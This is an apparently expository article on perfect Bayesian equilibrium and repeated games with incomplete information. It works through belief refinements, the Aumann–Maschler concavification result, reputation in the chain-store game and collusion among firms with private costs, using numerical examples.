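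At each point, the analyst still has to solve a fixed-point problem. With two players, two costs and two actions, the problem has four probabilities. Vasal and colleagues suggest dividing the search into 81 cases according to whether each probability is 0, 1 or in between. In 16 cases, every probability is 0 or 1, and the analyst only has to check that nobody wants to deviate. The first morning of the asymmetric equilibrium is one of these cases. The symmetric equilibrium falls under a harder case with two unknown probabilities. Ten players with two costs each would give 3²⁰ cases, about 3.5 billion.

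If the game has no last period, there is nowhere to start the backward pass. Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2016), in *Structured Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in Infinite Horizon Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, replace it with a single equation that applies in every period. The same function V must appear on both sides:

V(π, xᵢ) = expected value of R(x, a) + δ V(F(π, γ*, a), xᵢ′)

The unknowns are now V and the prescriptions γ*, and γ* must also satisfy the fixed-point condition. With one player, repeatedly updating a guess for V always converges to the solution. The proof of this relies on maximization, so it does not carry over to games. But if a bounded solution exists, the forward pass again produces a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

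Vasal and colleagues used a grid to solve an endless version of the public goods game for three discount factors. With δ = 0, players care only about the current period, so they play as they do on the second morning. High-cost players never contribute, and low-cost players tend not to contribute when the other player probably has a low cost.

Reputation matters at δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.95. When the public belief is that player 1 probably has a high cost, a low-cost player 1 declines to contribute over a wider range of beliefs about player 2. This misleads player 2 about player 1's cost and puts pressure on player 2 to contribute. High-cost players also begin to contribute at some beliefs, mainly when the public belief is that the other player probably has a high cost and they probably don't. They lose 0.2 when they contribute but gain 1 whenever the other player does, so two high-cost players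 can both gain by sharing the work.

Deception does not last long in these equilibria. In simulations with δ = 0.95, the players learned each other's costs almost perfectly within a few rounds from nearly every starting belief. Vasal and colleagues also compared average payoffs per round with two benchmarks for players with the same cost. In one, exactly one player contributes each round, and each does so half the time. In the other, each player contributes independently with the probability that gives the highest payoff.

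| Player's cost | Equilibrium payoff per round, δ = 0.95 | Perfect turn-sharing | Independent choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.2) | 0.865 to 0.894 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| High (1.2) | 0.300 to 0.395 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The equilibrium payoffs are close to those from perfect turn-sharing. The comparison is rough because the payoff ranges cover all public beliefs, including those where the two players probably have different costs, while the benchmarks assume equal costs. The ranges also cover only the equilibria that the numerical search found, all of which were symmetric.

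*Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* presents a more general method, PBE-CFR, that does not use the public belief. The algorithm applies to two-player games written out as trees of all possible moves. It adapts counterfactual regret minimization, which repeatedly adjusts strategies to reduce regret, the amount a player could have gained by acting differently. PBE-CFR measures this regret using the player's beliefs at each decision point and keeps those beliefs consistent with the strategies, even at points that the strategies never reach.

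The paper proves that PBE-CFR converges to a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, such as Alice and Bob's. It also reports good accuracy and running times in experiments on two classes of games that are not zero-sum. PBE-CFR can use the whole record, so it doesn't need a structured equilibrium to exist. But the tree needs a separate branch for every possible record, so it can grow exponentially with the number of periods.

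## Beliefs after an action nobody expected

In the asymmetric equilibrium of the public goods game, player 1 stays indoors on the first morning whether their cost is high or low. If player 1 clears the path anyway, Bayes' rule gives 0 ÷ 0 for the probability that the cost is high, because player 1 was not expected to do this at either cost. The analyst still has to specify what player 2 would believe in this case, because that belief affects what would follow from going out, and therefore whether player 1 stays indoors.

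The loosest definition, weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, applies Bayes' rule only to records that occur with positive probability and leaves all other beliefs free. Wolitzky (2024) warns in *Lecture 2* of an MIT course on game theory that this is often too permissive. The definition does not even require players to update sensibly on what happens after an unexpected action.

### What a public surprise settles

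When actions are public, everyone sees an unexpected action at the same time and knows who took it. If both neighbours clear the path on the first morning, only the belief about player 1 needs replacing. Player 2 did what a low-cost player 2 was expected to do, so everyone can still use Bayes' rule to infer that player 2's cost is low. If the neighbours had seen only that the path was clear, they might not have known that anything unexpected had happened.

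Fudenberg and Tirole (1991), in *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium*, built their definition on this advantage. It covers finite games with observed actions and independent types, where chance assigns the private states once, at the start. Besides optimal strategies, it has four requirements for beliefs, which Manea lists:

1. Beliefs about different players' private states remain independent after every record, including records that should never occur.
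2. Players use Bayes' rule wherever they can, even after a surprise.
3. The belief about a player responds only to that player's own actions.
4. Any two players hold the same belief about a third.

Under the second requirement, later updates start from the new belief. Suppose the neighbours had a third morning, and after a surprise on the first morning player 2 believed that player 1's cost was high with probability 0.5. If low-cost players contribute half the time on the second morning and high-cost players never do, then player 2 must raise this probability to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3 after seeing player 1 stay indoors. The belief can be chosen freely again only if player 1 takes another action that player 2 expected with probability zero.

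Game theorists summarise the third requirement as "no signalling what you don't know". Player 1 has no private information about player 2's cost, so nothing player 1 does can be evidence about it. An example in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium: Consistency Conditions for Practical Definitions* (Watson, 2025) shows that this principle is easy to violate by accident. Retold as a story, the example involves a seller whose product is equally likely to be good or bad. The seller doesn't know which it is, but chooses a test that the buyer will see. The buyer gains 1 from a good product and loses 2 from a bad one.

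The seller's best test passes every good product and half the bad ones. A product that passes is then good with probability 2/3, just enough for the buyer to buy. The seller makes a sale three times out of four, compared with half the time under a perfectly accurate test. Yet there is a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which the seller chooses the accurate test, because the buyer would treat a switch to the lenient one as proof that the product was bad, even though the seller chose the test without knowing the product's quality. This game lies outside Fudenberg and Tirole's class, and Watson proposes a more general condition that excludes such beliefs.

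The fourth requirement matters only with three or more players. In lecture slides from 2026, Battigalli uses a minimal definition that omits it, so two observers of the same surprise can form different beliefs about the player who caused it. One observer can also change their mind about that player because the other observer did something unexpected. Manea reports the objection that observers should not be required to agree, because different people may have different theories about something that was not supposed to happen. The usual reply is that equilibrium analysis already assumes that players agree about one another's strategies, so assuming that they agree about surprises is in the same spirit.

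### Surprises as mistakes

Sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, instead bases beliefs on trembles, in which every player takes each unintended action with some small probability. With trembles, every record can occur, so Bayes' rule always applies. A set of beliefs is consistent if it is the limit of the beliefs from some sequence of trembles as the trembles shrink to zero.

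The limiting belief depends on how likely high-cost players are to tremble, or contribute by mistake, relative to low-cost players. If both are equally likely to tremble, the probability that a player has a high cost stays at 0.1 after a surprise contribution. If high-cost players are three times as likely to tremble, it rises to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.9) = 0.25. If high-cost players tremble with probability ε and low-cost players with probability ε², it approaches 1 as ε shrinks. Rasmusen likewise notes that the equilibrium can depend on which trembles the analyst chooses.

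In the games Fudenberg and Tirole consider, every sequential equilibrium satisfies their conditions. According to Wolitzky, they proved that the converse also holds if the game has two stages or if each player has at most two types. The public goods game has two stages and at most two types per player, so requiring a sequential equilibrium adds no further restriction, and trembles can justify any belief about player 1 from 0 to 1.

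The concepts can differ in a longer game with three possible costs. Suppose the neighbours can also spread salt, and the first morning has convinced everyone that player 1's cost is low. On the second morning, low-cost players clear the path, while medium-cost and high-cost players would spread salt or stay indoors with equal probability. It would then be a surprise if player 1 spread salt or stayed indoors.

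Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions allow observers to conclude that the cost is medium if player 1 salts the path and high if player 1 stays indoors. But medium-cost and high-cost players behave identically, so neither action is evidence for one cost over the other. Sequential equilibrium therefore requires the odds of medium against high to be the same after either action. This disagreement between the two sets of requirements cannot arise with only two costs, because once everyone is certain of one cost, there is only one other to consider.

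Kreps and Wilson had hoped to justify the consistent beliefs that sequential equilibrium requires by showing that some alternative set of strategies could always explain how play had reached an unexpected point. But Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, found a game in which no sequential equilibrium has beliefs that can always be explained this way.

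*AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium* (Bonanno, 2010) replaces trembles with a ranking of histories by plausibility. After a surprise, players consider only the most plausible histories that fit what they have seen. This is simpler to check and also works when actions are hidden. But the ranking determines only which histories remain possible, not how likely each one is. If a contribution by a low-cost player 1 and one by a high-cost player 1 are equally plausible, the probability of a high cost could be 0.15 or 0.5, and the asymmetric equilibrium survives at 0.15 but not at 0.5.

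### What the dynamics rule out

In Fudenberg and Tirole's games, private states never change and each has a positive prior probability, so an observer who sees an unexpected action cannot end up believing in an impossible state. In the model of Ouyang and colleagues, states change and there are noisy public observations, which can make some states impossible. Ouyang and colleagues therefore add a requirement based on a signalling-free belief. An observer computes this belief from the prior, the transition probabilities and the public observations, treating the players' past actions as if they had followed a fixed schedule. Any state with probability zero under this belief must still have probability zero after an unexpected action.

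Suppose only high-cost players limp, and everyone sees player 1 limping. Even if player 1 then does something nobody expected of a high-cost player, the others are not allowed to conclude that player 1's cost is low. In the original public goods game, the signalling-free belief stays at 0.1 forever, so both costs remain possible and the requirement does not exclude any beliefs.

Ouyang and colleagues otherwise let the analyst choose the belief, and suggest the signalling-free belief itself as a simple default. Vasal and colleagues keep the belief held before the unexpected action, a kind of rule Rasmusen calls "passive conjectures".

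Both defaults give 0.1 after player 1's surprise contribution, but they can differ in longer games. Suppose player 2 stays indoors on the first of three mornings, which raises the probability of a high cost to 0.3, and then does something unexpected on the second. One default leaves the belief at 0.3, while the signalling-free default discards the earlier inference and returns it to 0.1. These values are on opposite sides of the 0.2 threshold for the last morning, so the choice of default can change who clears the path.

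### Testing the asymmetric equilibrium

If a surprise contribution leaves the belief about player 1 at 0.1, a low-cost player 1 stays indoors on the first morning, because staying indoors gives a payoff of 1.7 and contributing gives only 1.6.

Suppose instead that player 2 concludes that player 1's cost is high. With probability 0.9, player 2 has a low cost, which player 2's contribution has just revealed. Player 2 then clears the path alone on the second morning, and player 1 earns 1. With probability 0.1, player 2 has a high cost, and player 1 must clear the path again, earning 0.8. Including the 0.8 from the first morning, player 1's expected total is 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 1.78. A low-cost player 1 would rather deviate, so these strategies and this belief do not form an equilibrium.

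| How player 2 interprets the surprise | Probability that player 1's cost is high | Low-cost player 1's total from contributing | Does player 1 comply, for 1.70? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a low-cost player would do this | 0 | 1.60 | Yes |
| Both kinds are equally likely to slip | 0.10 | 1.60 | Yes |
| High-cost players are three times as likely to slip | 0.25 | 1.78 | No |
| Only a high-cost player would do this | 1 | 1.78 | No |

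The result changes at a belief of 0.2, which corresponds to high-cost players being 2.25 times as likely to slip as low-cost players. The exact belief above or below 0.2 does not matter, as long as the players use the randomized solution on the second morning when both beliefs are below 0.2.

### Surprises as deliberate choices

The belief under which the equilibrium fails is odd because it treats clearing snow as proof that clearing snow is expensive. Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions allow it, and so does sequential equilibrium. To reject it, an analyst has to ask who could have hoped to gain from the unexpected action. Wolitzky calls this forward induction, the principle that we should interpret a player's past actions as rational when possible instead of dismissing them as mistakes.

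The best-known version is the intuitive criterion, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed in 1987 for games in which one informed player acts and an uninformed player responds. It has two steps:

1. Rule out every type that would do worse by taking the surprising action than by complying, whatever the other player believed and however they best responded to that belief.
2. If some remaining type would gain from the action once the other player has drawn this conclusion, reject the equilibrium.

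Cho and Kreps illustrated it with a man choosing breakfast in front of a bully. The man is surly with probability 0.9 and wimpy with probability 0.1, and the bully wants to fight him only if he is wimpy. The man gets a payoff of 1 for his favourite breakfast, which is beer if he is surly and quiche if he is wimpy, and another 2 if he avoids a fight.

In one equilibrium, both types eat quiche because the bully would take beer as a sign of weakness and fight. A wimpy man already gets 3, his highest possible payoff, so he could never gain by ordering beer. A surly man gets only 2 and would get 3 if he ordered beer and the bully left him alone. The bully should therefore conclude that a beer drinker is surly and not fight him. A surly man would then order beer, so the equilibrium fails. The equilibrium in which both types drink beer survives the same reasoning, because only a wimpy man could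 gain by switching to quiche, and the bully would then fight him.

The public goods game does not quite fit this format, because player 2 also has a private cost and both players act again. But the same reasoning works if the whole second morning is treated as the response:

- A high-cost player 1 earns 1.62 by staying indoors. Contributing loses 0.2 on the first morning and can bring at most 1 on the second, for a total of at most 0.8. This type could never gain.
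- A low-cost player 1 earns 1.7 by staying indoors and could earn 1.78 by contributing, if player 2 drew the wrong conclusion. This type could hope to gain.

Player 2 should therefore conclude that player 1's cost is low. Player 2's belief falls to 0, contributing is worth 1.6, and player 1 stays indoors after all. The asymmetric equilibrium passes the intuitive criterion because the criterion excludes the belief that would break it.

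In other games, the criterion eliminates most of the equilibria. In a version of Spence's education model from Ohio State University lecture slides, a worker with productivity θ who gets e units of education at wage w has a payoff of w − e/θ. Productivity is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the employer pays the worker's expected productivity. In some equilibria, only workers with productivity 2 study, and they get between 1 and 2 units of education. In others, everyone gets the same amount, up to 0.5 units. In all of them, the employer can take any unexpected amount of education as a sign of low productivity.

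Cho and Kreps showed that only one equilibrium outcome in their version of the model is intuitive, as Noldeke and van Damme (1990) recount. In that outcome, the least able workers choose the education they would want anyway, and more able workers get just enough to distinguish themselves. With the numbers above, these amounts of education are 0 and 1.

Forward induction can also lead to conclusions that are hard to believe. Wolitzky describes a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Player 1 would get 9 from one outcome and 6 from the other, and can publicly destroy 2.5 of their own payoff before the two play. Destroying it makes sense only if player 1 is aiming for the 9, so player 2 should go along, which leaves player 1 with 6.5. But if player 1 can get 6.5 this way, they would never settle for 6, so keeping the 2.5 must also mean that they are aiming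 for the 9. Player 1 therefore gets the full 9 just because they could have destroyed some of their payoff. Wolitzky calls the argument slick and notes that its result depends on the order in which the analyst eliminates strategies.

### Reporting the choice

Some beliefs remain arbitrary even after all these tests. In the asymmetric equilibrium, every belief below 0.2 supports the same behaviour, so infinitely many combinations of strategies and beliefs produce the same outcome. Wolitzky notes that games often have a continuum of sequential equilibria but, for almost all payoffs, only finitely many sequential equilibrium outcomes. Reporting an outcome with the range of beliefs that supports it is therefore more informative than listing each belief as a separate equilibrium.

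The behaviour that follows a surprise can be arbitrary too. Suppose player 2 has also contributed and concludes that player 1's cost is low. Both costs are then known to be low on the second morning, and player 1 gets 0.8 in the randomized solution. If the players instead used the solution in which player 2 always contributes and player 1 never does, player 1's deviation would again be worth 1.78, even though the belief passes the intuitive criterion.

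Many applied papers don't state these choices. Watson complains that some name perfect Bayesian equilibrium as their solution concept without defining it, so readers have to guess which beliefs the analysis allows. An analyst should name the definition, identify the records with probability zero, and state the belief and later behaviour assumed after each. The analyst should then vary the belief and find where the result changes.

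For the public goods game, such a report could be short. The symmetric equilibrium needs no rule for surprises, because each player takes both actions with positive probability on the first morning, and no decisions remain after the second. The asymmetric equilibrium holds if a surprise contribution by player 1 leaves the probability of a high cost below 0.2 and the players then use the randomized solution. This check matters most when a computer searches for equilibria. A program using the method of Vasal and colleagues would miss the asymmetric equilibrium if its rule always set the probability of a high cost to 1 after a surprise.

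## Long games: how much a player's actions reveal

The backward pass starts from a known last period and needs a new set of solutions for every earlier period. Very long games often allow a shortcut, because an informed player can move the public belief substantially only a limited number of times. After that, the player's actions reveal almost nothing new, and the rest of the game is close to one in which the player does not use the private information.

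Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked this out while studying gradual disarmament. According to Sorin's review of their 1995 book, *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, the results first appeared in reports to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency between 1966 and 1968. The field grew out of these reports, even though they were very hard to obtain.

### One player knows the state

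In their basic model, chance picks one of two states, a with probability p or b with probability 1 − p, and the state never changes. Only player 1 learns the state. The players then play the same zero-sum game repeatedly, and each cares about the long-run average payoff. Both see all actions, but player 2 does not see the payoffs, which could reveal the state.

In *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, Renault (2018) works through three examples, one of which we will call the hiding game. Player 1 chooses Top or Bottom, player 2 chooses Left or Right, and player 2 pays player 1 the following amounts.

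| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 in state a, 0 in state b | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 in state a, 1 in state b |

Suppose p = 1/2. If the players met only once, player 1 would choose Top in state a and Bottom in state b, and would earn 1/2 on average whatever player 2 did. In a long game, that first move reveals the state. Player 2 then plays Right forever after seeing Top, or Left forever after seeing Bottom, and player 1 earns nothing more.

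Player 1 can instead ignore the information. On average, Top against Left then pays p and Bottom against Right pays 1 − p, so player 1 earns p(1 − p) against either column by playing Top with probability 1 − p in every period. This is the non-revealing value, u(p). At p = 1/2 it is 1/4, and player 1 cannot do better in the long run by using the information, because any use of it reveals the state to the opponent.

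Another of the examples amounts to the same game with the signs reversed, so player 1 loses 1 where the table shows a 1. Without the information, player 1 can expect −p(1 − p), or −1/4 at p = 1/2. With it, player 1 can avoid all losses by choosing Bottom in state a and Top in state b. These choices reveal the state to player 2 at once, but player 2 cannot use it to make player 1 lose, so the value of the long game is 0.

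In the third example, player 2 has three columns. Each cell gives the payoff in state a, then the payoff in state b.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 2, −2 |
| Bottom | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | −2, 2 |

With p = 1/2, player 1 earns nothing by hiding the state, because player 2 can play Right, which gives an average payoff of 0. Player 1 also earns nothing by revealing it, because player 2 then plays Middle in state a and Left in state b. But player 1 can earn 1 per period by revealing the state partially. In state a, player 1 picks Top with probability 3/4 and Bottom with probability 1/4, then repeats that row forever. In state b, the probabilities are reversed. After seeing Top, player 2 believes state a has probability 3/4. The average payoffs of Top are then 3, 1 and 1, so player 2 can hold player 1's payoff to 1 but no lower. The same is true of Bottom, by symmetry.

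### Splitting a belief

The third example works because player 1 can choose how far player 2's belief moves, within one constraint. Suppose player 1 takes action s with probability x(s) in state a, and with overall probability λ(s). By Bayes' rule, player 2's belief after s is p(s) = p × x(s) ÷ λ(s). The average of the possible new beliefs is then:

Σ_s λ(s) p(s) = p × Σ_s x(s) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. Beliefs in the public goods game are martingales. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, the probability that a neighbour's cost is high starts at 0.1, then becomes 0.3 with probability 1/3 or 0 with probability 2/3, so its expected value is still 0.1.

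The converse, known as the splitting lemma, is that player 1 can produce any set of new beliefs that averages to p. To do so, player 1 takes action s in state a with probability λ(s) × p(s) ÷ p, where λ(s) is the overall probability of s and p(s) is the belief in state a after s. To split 1/2 evenly into 3/4 and 1/4, player 1 plays Top in state a with probability 1/2 × 3/4 ÷ 1/2 = 3/4, as in the example.

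After a split, player 1 can stop using the information and earn u at whichever belief resulted. The best payoff from this plan is the highest average of u over beliefs that average to p. This is the height at p of a string pulled tight over the graph of u. The string traces the concavification of u, written cav u, which is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. Aumann and Maschler proved that the long-run value of the game equals cav u(p).

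| Example | Shape of u | u(1/2) | cav u(1/2) | What player 1 should do at p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding game | p(1 − p), already concave | 1/4 | 1/4 | Reveal nothing |
| Signs reversed | −p(1 − p), convex | −1/4 | 0 | Reveal everything |
| Three columns | Peaks of 1 at p = 1/4 and p = 3/4 | 0 | 1 | Reveal part, once |

Partial revelation also occurs in games that look quite different. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in a Zero-Sum Stopping Game with Asymmetric Foresight* (De Angelis, Hobson and Palczewski, 2026) studies two players who watch a randomly moving quantity. Either can end the game, and each would rather the other did. One of them knows whether the quantity will leave its range at the top or at the bottom. If it will leave at the top, this player stops at a random time. Whenever the informed player does not stop, the opponent becomes more confident that the quantity will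 leave at the bottom and stops sooner, as the informed player wants.

### Why player 1 cannot do better

The splitting argument shows that player 1 can get cav u. To show that player 2 can keep player 1 from getting more, the proof bounds how much the belief can move. Because the belief's expected change is zero in every period, the expected sum of its squared changes over T periods equals the expected value of p_T² − p², where p is the initial belief and p_T is the final one. This value is at most p(1 − p).

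At p = 1/2 the budget is 0.25. A movement of at least 0.1 uses up at least 0.01, so at most 25 such movements can occur on average, even in a game of a million periods. In all other periods, player 1 must behave nearly the same way in both states, and so can earn little more than u at the current belief. Those beliefs average to p, so player 1's long-run payoff cannot exceed cav u(p).

Renault also shows that with two states, the value of the T-period game exceeds cav u(p) by at most 2M√(p(1 − p)) ÷ √T, where M is the largest payoff in absolute size. In the hiding game with p = 1/2, this bound is 1/√T, so player 1's average payoff is at most 0.35 over 100 periods and at most 0.26 over 10,000, compared with 0.25 in the limit. The value never rises as the game gets longer.

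The argument so far has a gap, because player 2 can follow the belief only by knowing player 1's strategy, and player 1 might bluff. Aumann and Maschler closed this gap with a method due to David Blackwell that does not use beliefs. In the hiding game, player 2 uses only the public actions to compute two running averages of what player 1 would have earned so far, one if the state were a and the other if it were b. Player 2 tries to push each average down to 1/4.

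If only the average for state a is above 1/4, player 2 plays Right. If only the average for state b is above 1/4, player 2 plays Left. If both are, player 2 randomizes, playing Left with probability equal to b's share of the total excess over 1/4. For example, if a's excess is three times b's, that probability is 1/4. Over time, any excess in either average shrinks toward zero, whatever player 1 does and whatever player 2 believes.

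### How far the theorem stretches

A long-run average is only one way to score an endless game. An investor, for example, may also care about how much profits fluctuate. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan, 2025) extends half of the theorem to all tail-measurable payoffs, which stay the same when any finite number of periods are changed. Long-run averages qualify, but discounted payoffs do not, because changing early periods can change the total.

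They prove that the most player 1 can guarantee is still cav u(p). Player 1 needs to reveal information only once, at the start. Delaying would gain nothing, because player 2 could wait for the last revelation and play well from then on, without the wait affecting the payoff.

In their proof, player 2 divides the game into blocks. Within a block, player 2 plays as if nobody knew the state, using the belief held when the block began. A new block starts when the belief has moved far enough. Since the belief is a martingale, it converges, so there are finitely many blocks. But player 2 has to know player 1's strategy to follow the belief, and the bluff-proof method is not available because single periods have no payoffs to track. Castellon Koltun and colleagues construct a two-state game in which player 2, without knowing player 1's strategy, cannot be sure of holding player 1's payoff down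 to the amount player 1 can guarantee, so the game has no value.

The same thing can happen with ordinary averages if each player has a private state. Renault describes a game by Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir with two equally likely states for each player, in which player 1 can guarantee only −1/4 and player 2 can guarantee only 0. Each player would like the other to reveal information first. A player who knows the opponent's strategy can wait until the opponent has revealed nearly all the information they ever will, and only then use their own. The values of the finite games still converge as the games get longer, so the difficulty is finding one strategy that is good for all long games.

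Outside zero-sum games, the belief is still a martingale and still converges. *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* (2008) shows that when players are patient but discount the future, equilibria with finitely many revelations come arbitrarily close to every Nash equilibrium payoff. Without discounting, according to the same paper, some equilibrium payoffs cannot be reached with any finite number of revelations.

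### A reputation for fighting

Player 1 in the hiding game wants to keep a secret, while the informed player in the chain-store game, a monopolist, wants others to believe something false. The monopolist faces a series of possible entrants, one per period, and each entrant sees everything that happened before.

| What happens | Entrant's payoff | Monopolist's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The entrant stays out | 0 | v |
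| The entrant comes in and the monopolist gives way | k | 0 |
| The entrant comes in and the monopolist fights | −c | −x |

Reinhard Selten pointed out in 1978 that backward induction gives an implausible answer. The monopolist has no reason to fight the last entrant, so the last entrant comes in regardless of what happened earlier. Fighting the second-to-last entrant therefore deters nobody, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier entrant. Every entrant comes in, and the monopolist always gives way. Selten thought that real entrants who had watched several fights would reconsider entering.

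In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, resolved the paradox by giving the monopolist a private state. With some low probability the monopolist is tough, meaning that it always fights. Otherwise it is normal and has the payoffs in the table. Its reputation is the public belief that it is tough.

For example, let k = c = 1, and suppose deterring the next entrant is worth more to the monopolist than a fight costs. The last entrant comes in if the monopolist's reputation is below 1/2. One period earlier, a normal monopolist with a reputation of 0.1 cannot always give way in equilibrium, because a fight would then prove that it was tough, so it would want to fight. It cannot always fight either, because a fight would then leave its reputation at 0.1 and the last entrant would come in anyway. It therefore randomizes so that a fight raises its reputation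 to exactly 1/2. By Bayes' rule, the overall probability of a fight must be 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2.

In general, the second-to-last entrant expects a fight with probability twice the reputation, and stays out if the reputation is above 1/4. The cutoff is 1/8 for the entrant before that, and it halves again for each earlier entrant. Suppose there are 20 entrants and the initial reputation is 1%. The cutoff is below 1% as long as at least seven entrants remain, counting the current one, so the first 14 stay out and a normal monopolist doesn't have to fight any of them.

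### When news about the monopolist arrives

Entrants usually have evidence about a company beyond its past fights. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) adds a noisy public signal of the monopolist's type at the end of every period. There is still essentially one equilibrium outcome, and each entrant still enters when the monopolist's reputation is below a cutoff that rises towards the end of the game. But the reputation now changes with the signals as well as with the monopolist's actions.

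The monopolist's reputation is a martingale under the entrants' beliefs. But a normal monopolist knows its own type, so it expects the news to lower its reputation. A longer game therefore has more future entrants to deter, but also more news to undo the deterrence.

Dilmé and Kolb find that the outcome depends on x, the cost of a fight. If x is at or below a threshold, the old result still holds, and a long enough game deters early entrants no matter how low the monopolist's initial reputation is. If x is above the threshold, a monopolist with a low enough reputation faces entry from the first period, no matter how long the game is. In that case, as the game gets longer, a normal monopolist faces entry in nearly every period.

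Even a very patient monopolist will fight only if the cost is below a threshold. As the discount factor δ approaches 1, this threshold approaches v × (E[τ] − 1), where τ is the number of periods until the news has undone the effect of one fight. A fight is therefore worth its cost only if it brings enough quiet periods before the reputation has to be rebuilt. If deterrence were permanent, it would be worth v ÷ (1 − δ), which grows without limit as δ approaches 1, so a patient enough monopolist would accept any cost.

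In one of the paper's examples, the signal is normally distributed, with mean 1 for a tough monopolist and mean 0 for a normal one. With k = c and a standard deviation of 1.5, the paper's formulas put the limiting threshold between about 2.1v and 4.9v. The fighting cost in its numerical illustration is 5v, above that range, so full deterrence never emerges. With a standard deviation of 30, the signal is so noisy that the threshold exceeds 1,200v, and the classic result holds for almost any reasonable fighting cost.

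### States that keep changing

So far the private state has been fixed, so once it was revealed, it stayed known. If the state changes over time, players can have new private information after each change. Yamamoto's folk theorem covers changing states that nobody observes, but here each player observes their own.

In this version of the hiding game, the state stays the same from one period to the next with probability q. Escobar and Toikka (2013), in *Efficiency in Games with Markovian Private Information*, report that the value to a patient player 1 is q ÷ (4q − 1) for q between 1/2 and 2/3. The last row of the table is Aumann and Maschler's case, in which the state is fixed and the prior is 1/2.

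| Probability that the state stays the same | Long-run value to player 1 |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.43 |
| 2/3 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.25 |

At q = 1/2, yesterday's state does not help predict today's, so player 1 can use the information freely. At q = 2/3, using it freely would earn only 1/3, because player 2 would know yesterday's state and guess that it had not changed. Ignoring the information would earn 1/4. Player 1 does best by using the information only partly, and the more persistent the state is, the more each use reduces player 1's later payoffs.

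In a zero-sum game, player 1 has no reason to tell player 2 anything. When both can gain from cooperating, they may want to share their private states, but they may not be able to trust each other's reports.

### Firms that announce their costs

*Collusion With Persistent Cost Shocks* (Athey and Bagwell, 2008) studies firms that want to keep prices high and have the lowest-cost firm produce. Each firm privately sees its own cost, which changes over time but tends to persist. In each period of a working-paper version (Athey and Bagwell, 2004), firms see their costs and then announce them publicly, possibly falsely. They then set prices and the maximum quantities they are willing to sell, all of which everyone can see. Customers pay up to a fixed maximum price.

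Since costs are independent across firms and all actions are public, every rival holds the same belief about a given firm. But if the firm that announces the lowest cost gets the market, a high-cost firm will claim to have a low cost. High-cost firms will tell the truth only if announcing a low cost today means giving up some of the market later. If costs are persistent, a firm that truthfully announced a low cost will probably still be the cheaper producer then, so making it give up market share is wasteful.

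If costs never change, the waste can outweigh the benefit. Athey and Bagwell prove that for patient firms and a broad class of cost distributions, the best scheme is for all firms to charge the maximum price and share the market equally, whatever their costs. As in the hiding game, players do best by not using their private information, but here the reason is the profit lost in keeping firms honest rather than the risk of being exploited.

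If costs do change, firms can do better. The 2004 version gives an example with two firms and a maximum price of 2.2, where each firm's cost is either 1 or 2 and stays the same from one period to the next with probability 0.9. In the simplest improvement, firms announce their costs only in odd periods. The low-cost firm then gets a larger market share in exchange for a smaller one in the next period.

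| Scheme | Average cost of production | Firms' joint profit per period |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1.50 | 0.70 |
| Odd–even shares, discount factor 0.764 | 1.494 | 0.706 |
| Odd–even shares that also depend on earlier announcements, discount factor 0.854 | 1.41 | 0.79 |
| Lowest-cost firm always produces | 1.25 | 0.95 |

In the second row, a firm with the lower cost gets 57.8% of the market in the odd period and 43.2% in the even one. It usually still has the lower cost in the even period, so this arrangement gains almost nothing. The arrangement in the third row does better by postponing repayment until the two firms have the same cost, when shifting sales from one to the other wastes nothing.

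Athey and Bagwell show that when each firm has two possible costs, firms can reach the highest conceivable joint profit if they are patient enough, relative to how persistent costs are, to wait for periods in which their costs match. Less patient firms cannot reach it. If costs never change, firms with different costs would wait forever.

### Testing reports against statistics

Escobar and Toikka prove a much more general result. Their players also see their own changing states, send public messages and then take public actions. If players are patient enough, they can get arbitrarily close to almost any Pareto-efficient outcome (one where nobody can gain without someone else losing) that gives each player more than a certain punishment payoff.

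They audit the reports. In their example, firm 1's cost is L or H and firm 2's is M or V, with L < M < H < V. Each cost stays the same from one period to the next with probability q. Firm 2 should make the sale only when firm 1's cost is H and its own is M, which happens in a quarter of all periods.

Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein earlier proposed giving each firm a budget of reports. Over T periods, firm 2 must report M exactly T/2 times. This works if costs are drawn afresh in every period, because firm 2 cannot predict when a false report would raise its profit. If costs are persistent, firm 2 can predict this from firm 1's past reports. Suppose firm 2 reports M whenever firm 1 reported H in the previous period. Firm 2 still uses each report about half the time, but it now makes the sale in a fraction q/2 of the periods. If q = 0.9, that is 45% instead of 25%. With M = 2, V = 4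 and a price of 10, its average profit rises from 2 to 3.15, even though its cost is very high in half of the periods when it sells.

Escobar and Toikka therefore test more than the overall frequency. They group the periods by what both firms reported last time and what firm 1 reports now, and check firm 2's reports within each group. After reporting V, firm 2 should report M only 10% of the time, whatever firm 1 has reported. The scheming firm reports M every time after firm 1 reports H, so it fails the test. From then on, the mechanism replaces the firm's reports with random ones that have the right statistics.

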